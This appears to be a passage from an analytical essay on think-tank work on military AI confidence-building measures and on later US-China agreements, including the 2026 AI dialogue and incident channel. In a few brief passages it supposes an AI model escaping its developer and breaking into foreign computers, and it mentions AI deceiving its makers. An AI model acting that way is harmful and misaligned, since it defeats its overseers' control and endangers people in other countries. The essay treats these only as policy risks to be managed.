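CNAS was working on loss of control before it published anything by Horowitz and Scharre on confidence-building measures. A grant in August 2017 allowed Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, to write *Technology Roulette*, a report for the national security community on managing the risks of losing control of advanced technology. Open Philanthropy then paid for him to take these ideas to officials in the United States and abroad.

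Two later grants are much larger. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records a $5.1 million grant in July 2022, a figure updated in April 2024. The date of the smaller grant, for a working group on confidence-building measures, comes from a third-party database, Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
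|---|---|---|---|
| After August 2017 | $400,352 | Danzig's outreach on technological risks | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2020 | $116,744 | Scharre's projects on AI and security | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2021 | $101,187 | Working group on CBMs for military AI | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, three years | Good Ventures |
| Later renewal | $8,324,325 | AI policy and governance, three years | Good Ventures |

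On August 17, 2022, a month after the first of the two large grants, CNAS (2022) announced a project on AI safety and stability, with Open Philanthropy's support. Its three lines of work were preventing catastrophic AI failures, improving the Pentagon's processes for safe AI, and governing compute, the chips and data centers that advanced AI needs. ChatGPT did not come out until November, so excitement over chatbots can't explain the launch, and money is a likelier cause. That excitement may explain why CNAS produced so much on AI afterward.

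The credibility argument could still hold, because the funder may have picked CNAS for its standing with the military. Muehlhauser had reviewed the CBM report, and Open Philanthropy filed the CBM working group under risks from advanced AI, so it evidently saw some connection between the two. If CNAS was funded for that standing, military work did help, though it helped an institution that was already well known in Washington. The grant pages are only a few sentences long and do not explain the choice.

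The subject matter has since changed a lot. In 2024 Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers published *Catalyzing Crisis*, on AI and catastrophes. Drexel published another report in April 2025, and in announcing it CNAS (2025) warned of AI-enabled catastrophes and of a race to the bottom if the two superpowers had nearly equal AI, while giving cooperation with China little chance. CNAS now calls the project *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, and its remit includes "risks of future misalignment or loss of control." Founders Pledge, another funder concerned with catastrophic risk, gave $156,770 for work on how the government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI, according to its *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*.

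Some of this work is not what someone worried about catastrophe would want. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) treats large-scale misalignment or loss of control as one of five ways that AGI could shift power between the United States and China. It recommends putting AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing, but also that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which could make a race more dangerous. Not all the writers on CNAS's site assume AGI is possible, and a commentary posted there in December 2025 urged humility because "no one knows whether AGI is possible."

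Scharre, now CNAS's executive vice president, published *The AGI Moment* in September 2026. He has also discussed the dangers of war at machine speed with 80,000 Hours, whose audience includes many people worried about catastrophic risk. That discussion brought a defense expert's views to an AI safety audience, but the credibility argument depends on defense officials listening to people from AI safety.

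CNAS does not credit its earlier military work with leading it into AI safety policy. Its 2022 announcement mentions confidence-building measures only as something to explore, and the current project page lists the 2021 report last among its further reading. CNAS came closest with a general remark in November 2026, describing its new AI Policy Lab as an expansion of its "decade-plus leadership" on AI.

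### Soldiers, officials and engineers

The premise that defense policy needs people who can talk to more than one community has somewhat better support. In *Toward a Balanced Approach*, Seraphin and Miles compared two historical cases and interviewed twelve experts on AI and autonomy. Both work at the Emerging Technologies Institute, which belongs to a defense industry association.

Their negative example is the US government's 2014 pause on funding for gain-of-function research, experiments that can change how a pathogen causes disease. Scientists had no agreed definition of the term, and the pause unintentionally stopped some work on seasonal flu vaccines. After public symposiums, the government decided to review only the small share of experiments that carried serious risk. Their positive example is the F-35 fighter, whose program office brings together engineers, military users and policy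 staff from several countries. Partners could get the changes they needed, such as a drag chute for Norway's icy runways, while the Pentagon kept its most sensitive stealth technology to itself.

The interviewees said that policy and military voices often overwhelm technical ones, and that policy debates rarely start from a realistic mission. That fits the hope that someone who understands both sides would be useful. But Seraphin and Miles credit the F-35's success to how its program office is organized, not to any trusted individual, and they chose the two cases because the outcomes were clear-cut. They were also writing about autonomous weapons, and an engineer who can explain to a general why target recognition fails in fog may get no further than anyone else when warning that AI might deceive its makers.

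### Who would count as a test

Danzig's career fits a different theory from the one used to encourage newcomers to work on military AI. He had been Secretary of the Navy before he wrote about losing control of technology, so he already had standing.

Scharre and Horowitz come up in this debate because they did well. A fairer sample would include everyone whose concern about catastrophic risk led them to attend the CNAS workshops in 2019 and 2020 or join the later working group on CBMs, however their careers turned out. Those careers would also need to be compared with the careers of people who had the same concern but went straight into AI policy. Without that comparison, a good job in 2026 might only reflect the growth in demand for AI expertise after ChatGPT.

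## What governments have adopted since 2021

If the credibility argument is right that military AI work helps advance AI safety policy, the ideas and people from that work should also appear in later international agreements on advanced AI. Since 2021 the United States has led a declaration on military AI, made a statement with China about nuclear weapons, and started a dialogue with China about AI in general. Much of this resembles the CNAS proposals, but little of it has a documented connection to the people who made them.

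### The 2023 Political Declaration

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not require states to give up any weapons or allow outside verification. States that endorse it agree to put military AI through legal review, define what each system is for, test it throughout its life and train operators to resist automation bias. They also agree to have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences and to make sure their militaries can switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

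The declaration resembles the published principles and the code of conduct in the CNAS report, and Horowitz's authorship also links the two. But the declaration deals only with military AI, so it is not evidence that such work helps AI safety more broadly.

By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. China and Russia, the rivals with which the United States most needs such understandings, had not. The February 2023 version had also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the United States removed that passage in November 2023. Neither the American nor the Chinese wording on the 2026 AI dialogue mentions the declaration, so it is hard to see it as the foundation for what came later.

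### The OpenAI and Berkeley workshop

The clearest case of CBM ideas moving from military AI to advanced AI happened outside government. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted a workshop on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., August 2023) presents the proceedings. Some participants chose to stay anonymous, but the named contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, think tanks and universities. Two were from CNAS, including Bill Drexel, who co-wrote its 2024 report on AI catastrophes.

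The group settled on these measures:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- published documents describing a model and its risks, such as system cards
- watermarks and other ways to trace where content came from
- joint exercises, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- sharing datasets and evaluations

Shoker and colleagues cite two of Horowitz's papers on CBMs for military AI, and take from the one he wrote with Lauren Kahn the idea that CBMs can "start small" and grow into formal rules. They also had practical reasons to borrow this approach. The UN talks on conventional weapons cover things that are obviously weapons, and a language model usually isn't one, even if it could affect how a conflict unfolds. Voluntary measures are also easier to change as new abilities come to light, which often happens only after a developer has finished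 training a model.

The proceedings also offer a partial solution to the dilemma in the CNAS report, where better testing makes a rival's weapons both safer and more effective. According to Shoker and colleagues, research on performance and research on safety are separate pursuits for foundation models. For example, explaining nuclear physics is a capability, while refusing to give details of how to build a bomb is a safety measure, and a lab can share its work on refusals without sharing how it taught the model physics. This separation works less well for an AI agent that a military wants to follow orders reliably, because reliability makes the agent more useful as well as safer.

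Companies could adopt most of these measures themselves, and system cards were already common practice. The workshop therefore shows that people who build advanced AI have listened to CBM specialists. But the participants chose to focus on human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons and escalation through misperception, not on loss of control over an AI system.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

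In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Of everything governments have adopted, this agreement is the closest to a specific proposal in the CNAS report, the pledge that a human must make every launch decision.

The statement still falls short of that proposal. Only two nuclear powers took part, and the commitment was one sentence in an account of a meeting between leaders. It also allows software to produce the warning on which a human acts. A president who has eight minutes to decide, and whose only information comes from a machine, has only limited control. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) sees new risks as two nuclear powers bring AI into their military decision-making.

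The documented links are also weak. Horowitz and Scharre advised the congressional commission that recommended an American pledge of this kind in 2021. But Horowitz had left the Pentagon three months before Biden and Xi met, and no published account connects either man to the wording.

### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

By 2026 the subject had widened to AI in general. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that the risks of frontier (most advanced) models would be near the top of the agenda when Donald Trump hosted Xi in Washington that September. Shortly before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state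 news agency Xinhua, placed these AI talks within consultations on economics and trade.

The two governments announced the result at the end of the visit. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," with a separate "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." The Chinese version uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and describes the channel as being for "AI incidents." "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report that prints both texts, so the title does not mean that the two countries agreed to discuss machines smarter than people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government kept using the old one.

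The more important difference is in emphasis. China's account of the leaders' meeting included a promise to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and the principle that "AI must be kept under human control." The American passage on the dialogue is about exchanging views on risks and benefits. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Beijing's language sounds closer to the concerns of people worried about catastrophic AI risk, but Julian Gewirtz, a former Biden official, has pointed out that Chinese warnings about control also refer to political control.

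At the same summit, the two sides said they would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This could be mistaken for a military AI measure because it resembles the direct line between militaries in the CNAS report, but the commitment was not specifically about AI, and China's one-page statement gave few details.

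In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the AI talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans overseeing them, and that the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later, the channel was still in development. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing models. If they do, it will be the closest any government has come to joining the two senses of "safety," because the exchange would cover test and evaluation, which was central to the CNAS report, for the models that people worry about losing control of.

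### The November understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried in AsiaOne, quotes him describing the commitment in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes," the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions," and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

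These promises differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing whom to fire at. A ban on launching a major operation without a human would not, because a general could approve the operation and leave thousands of smaller decisions to machines. Requiring human involvement is also weaker than requiring human control. The Pentagon's directive does not require a human "in the loop" for every weapon, so the broad reading would really change American policy, while the narrow one would change very little.

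The official Chinese account doesn't settle which reading is right. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control," but the article mentions no agreement on military decisions. Trump used the trip to reject global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The leaders' next chance to explain it is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

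For now, the understanding is best treated as an American minister's description of a conversation. It may still matter, because if Beijing does not dispute the description, American officials can cite it to Beijing the next time the subject comes up.

### Why Lonergan calls the September steps CBMs

Erica Lonergan, writing two weeks before Shenzhen, argued that the September steps are CBMs and not arms control. They would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance of AI power, and they include no way to verify or enforce anything. But they could make each side less opaque to the other and give them a way to talk before an accident turns into a confrontation. She thinks both governments face the same tradeoff, because they are competing hard for an advantage in AI but also fear what it could do to decisions about nuclear weapons.

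Her classification is right, and the best reason for it is that neither country gave up anything in September. The lack of verification is a weaker reason, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system either and is still arms control, since its members gave up a kind of weapon. The November understanding is harder to classify. If Bessent's account is accurate, both sides would forgo a particular use of AI, which would usually count as arms control. But Horowitz and Scharre counted the similar nuclear pledge as a CBM, and without a text or a means of checking, the understanding works mostly as a signal of intent.

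The limits that Lonergan identifies matter a great deal for catastrophic AI risk. Suppose an American company discovers that one of its models has escaped and is breaking into computers in China. With a working channel, American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts within the hour. But the channel would not have stopped the company from training the model, and it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident. Like the officers watching the patrol boat turn toward them, Chinese officials would have to judge whether the act was deliberate. CBM specialists have long thought about that problem, which is the best reason to involve one in designing the channel.

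### Matching the agreements to the 2021 proposals

| Step | CNAS proposal it resembles | Documented link |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Published principles, code of conduct, testing | Horowitz named as author |
| OpenAI and Berkeley workshop, 2023 (not a government agreement) | Sharing safety research, direct lines | CNAS participants; citations of Horowitz's papers |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Human control of nuclear launch | None known |
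| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Official talks, shared testing practices | None known |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Direct line between militaries | None known |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | Nuclear pledge, widened to other military decisions | None known |

The CNAS report looks prescient in the table partly because it covered so much ground. Horowitz and Scharre listed a dozen or so measures, from publishing principles to banning uncrewed nuclear bombers, so almost any cautious agreement about military AI would match one of them. The matches are also mostly with the least distinctive items. A diplomat who had never heard of CNAS would still know about the 1963 hotline and could easily propose another. The US government and the workshop participants may have borrowed from Cold War practice independently of each other.

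An agreement between two governments to mark autonomous vessels with a special signal, or to follow rules for encounters between uncrewed boats, would be better evidence of Horowitz and Scharre's influence because these proposals are distinctive. None of the agreements in the table includes either measure. The shared word "incident" is also misleading, since the 2021 proposal dealt with encounters between military machines, while the 2026 channel is for serious failures of advanced AI models.

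The known participants also give the credibility argument little support. Bessent and He are economic officials, and the talks took place alongside trade negotiations. Years of building trust at the Pentagon would not obviously have earned anyone a place in the talks. Specialists in military AI may have advised the American side, but nobody has said so publicly. The Institute for Security and Technology had a contributor at the 2023 workshop, and its staff wrote about the incident line in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), but US officials had already announced the plan by then.

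### New capabilities as the cause

The simplest rival explanation is that AI became more alarming. Gewirtz points to the effect that Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had on thinking in Beijing. On this view, Chinese leaders could see from what the new models did that AI was a security problem, and did not need an American think tank to persuade them.

The 2026 agreements fit this explanation well. They concern advanced models and how to test them before release, and Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. But Mythos cannot explain the 2024 nuclear statement, which came before it. And according to Lonergan, the Americans proposed the dialogue, so a change of mind in Beijing would explain why China accepted but not why Washington asked. Domestic pressure may also have played a part, since the September announcement followed weeks of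 calls from prominent people for stricter regulation. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times gave an explanation more flattering to China, that Washington was afraid of losing the AI race.

New capabilities and older ideas could also have worked together. Governments may have acted in 2026 because a model frightened them, and chosen a dialogue and an incident channel because of years of writing about CBMs. Rob Wiblin's point about shocks would predict this. Showing it would require evidence that the plan would have looked different without the earlier work, which will be difficult because a hotline is such an obvious idea.

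Drafting records would be the most useful evidence of influence. The case would be much stronger if the first American memo on the incident channel borrowed definitions from the 2023 proceedings, or if its author had worked on confidence-building measures. It would be weak if the memo began as a response to a briefing on Mythos and drew only on the Cold War hotline. Such records usually stay secret for years, but interviews with the staff who prepared the September summit could come much sooner.

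The design of the finished channel will also provide some evidence. CBM specialists would probably press for an agreed definition of an incident and a regular meeting to review complaints, the feature that kept the 1972 naval agreement working. A channel set up only to calm a moment of alarm could omit both. Staffing would be better evidence on the credibility argument, which is about people as much as ideas. That argument would be stronger if either government asked someone who had entered military AI because of catastrophic risk to help run the talks.
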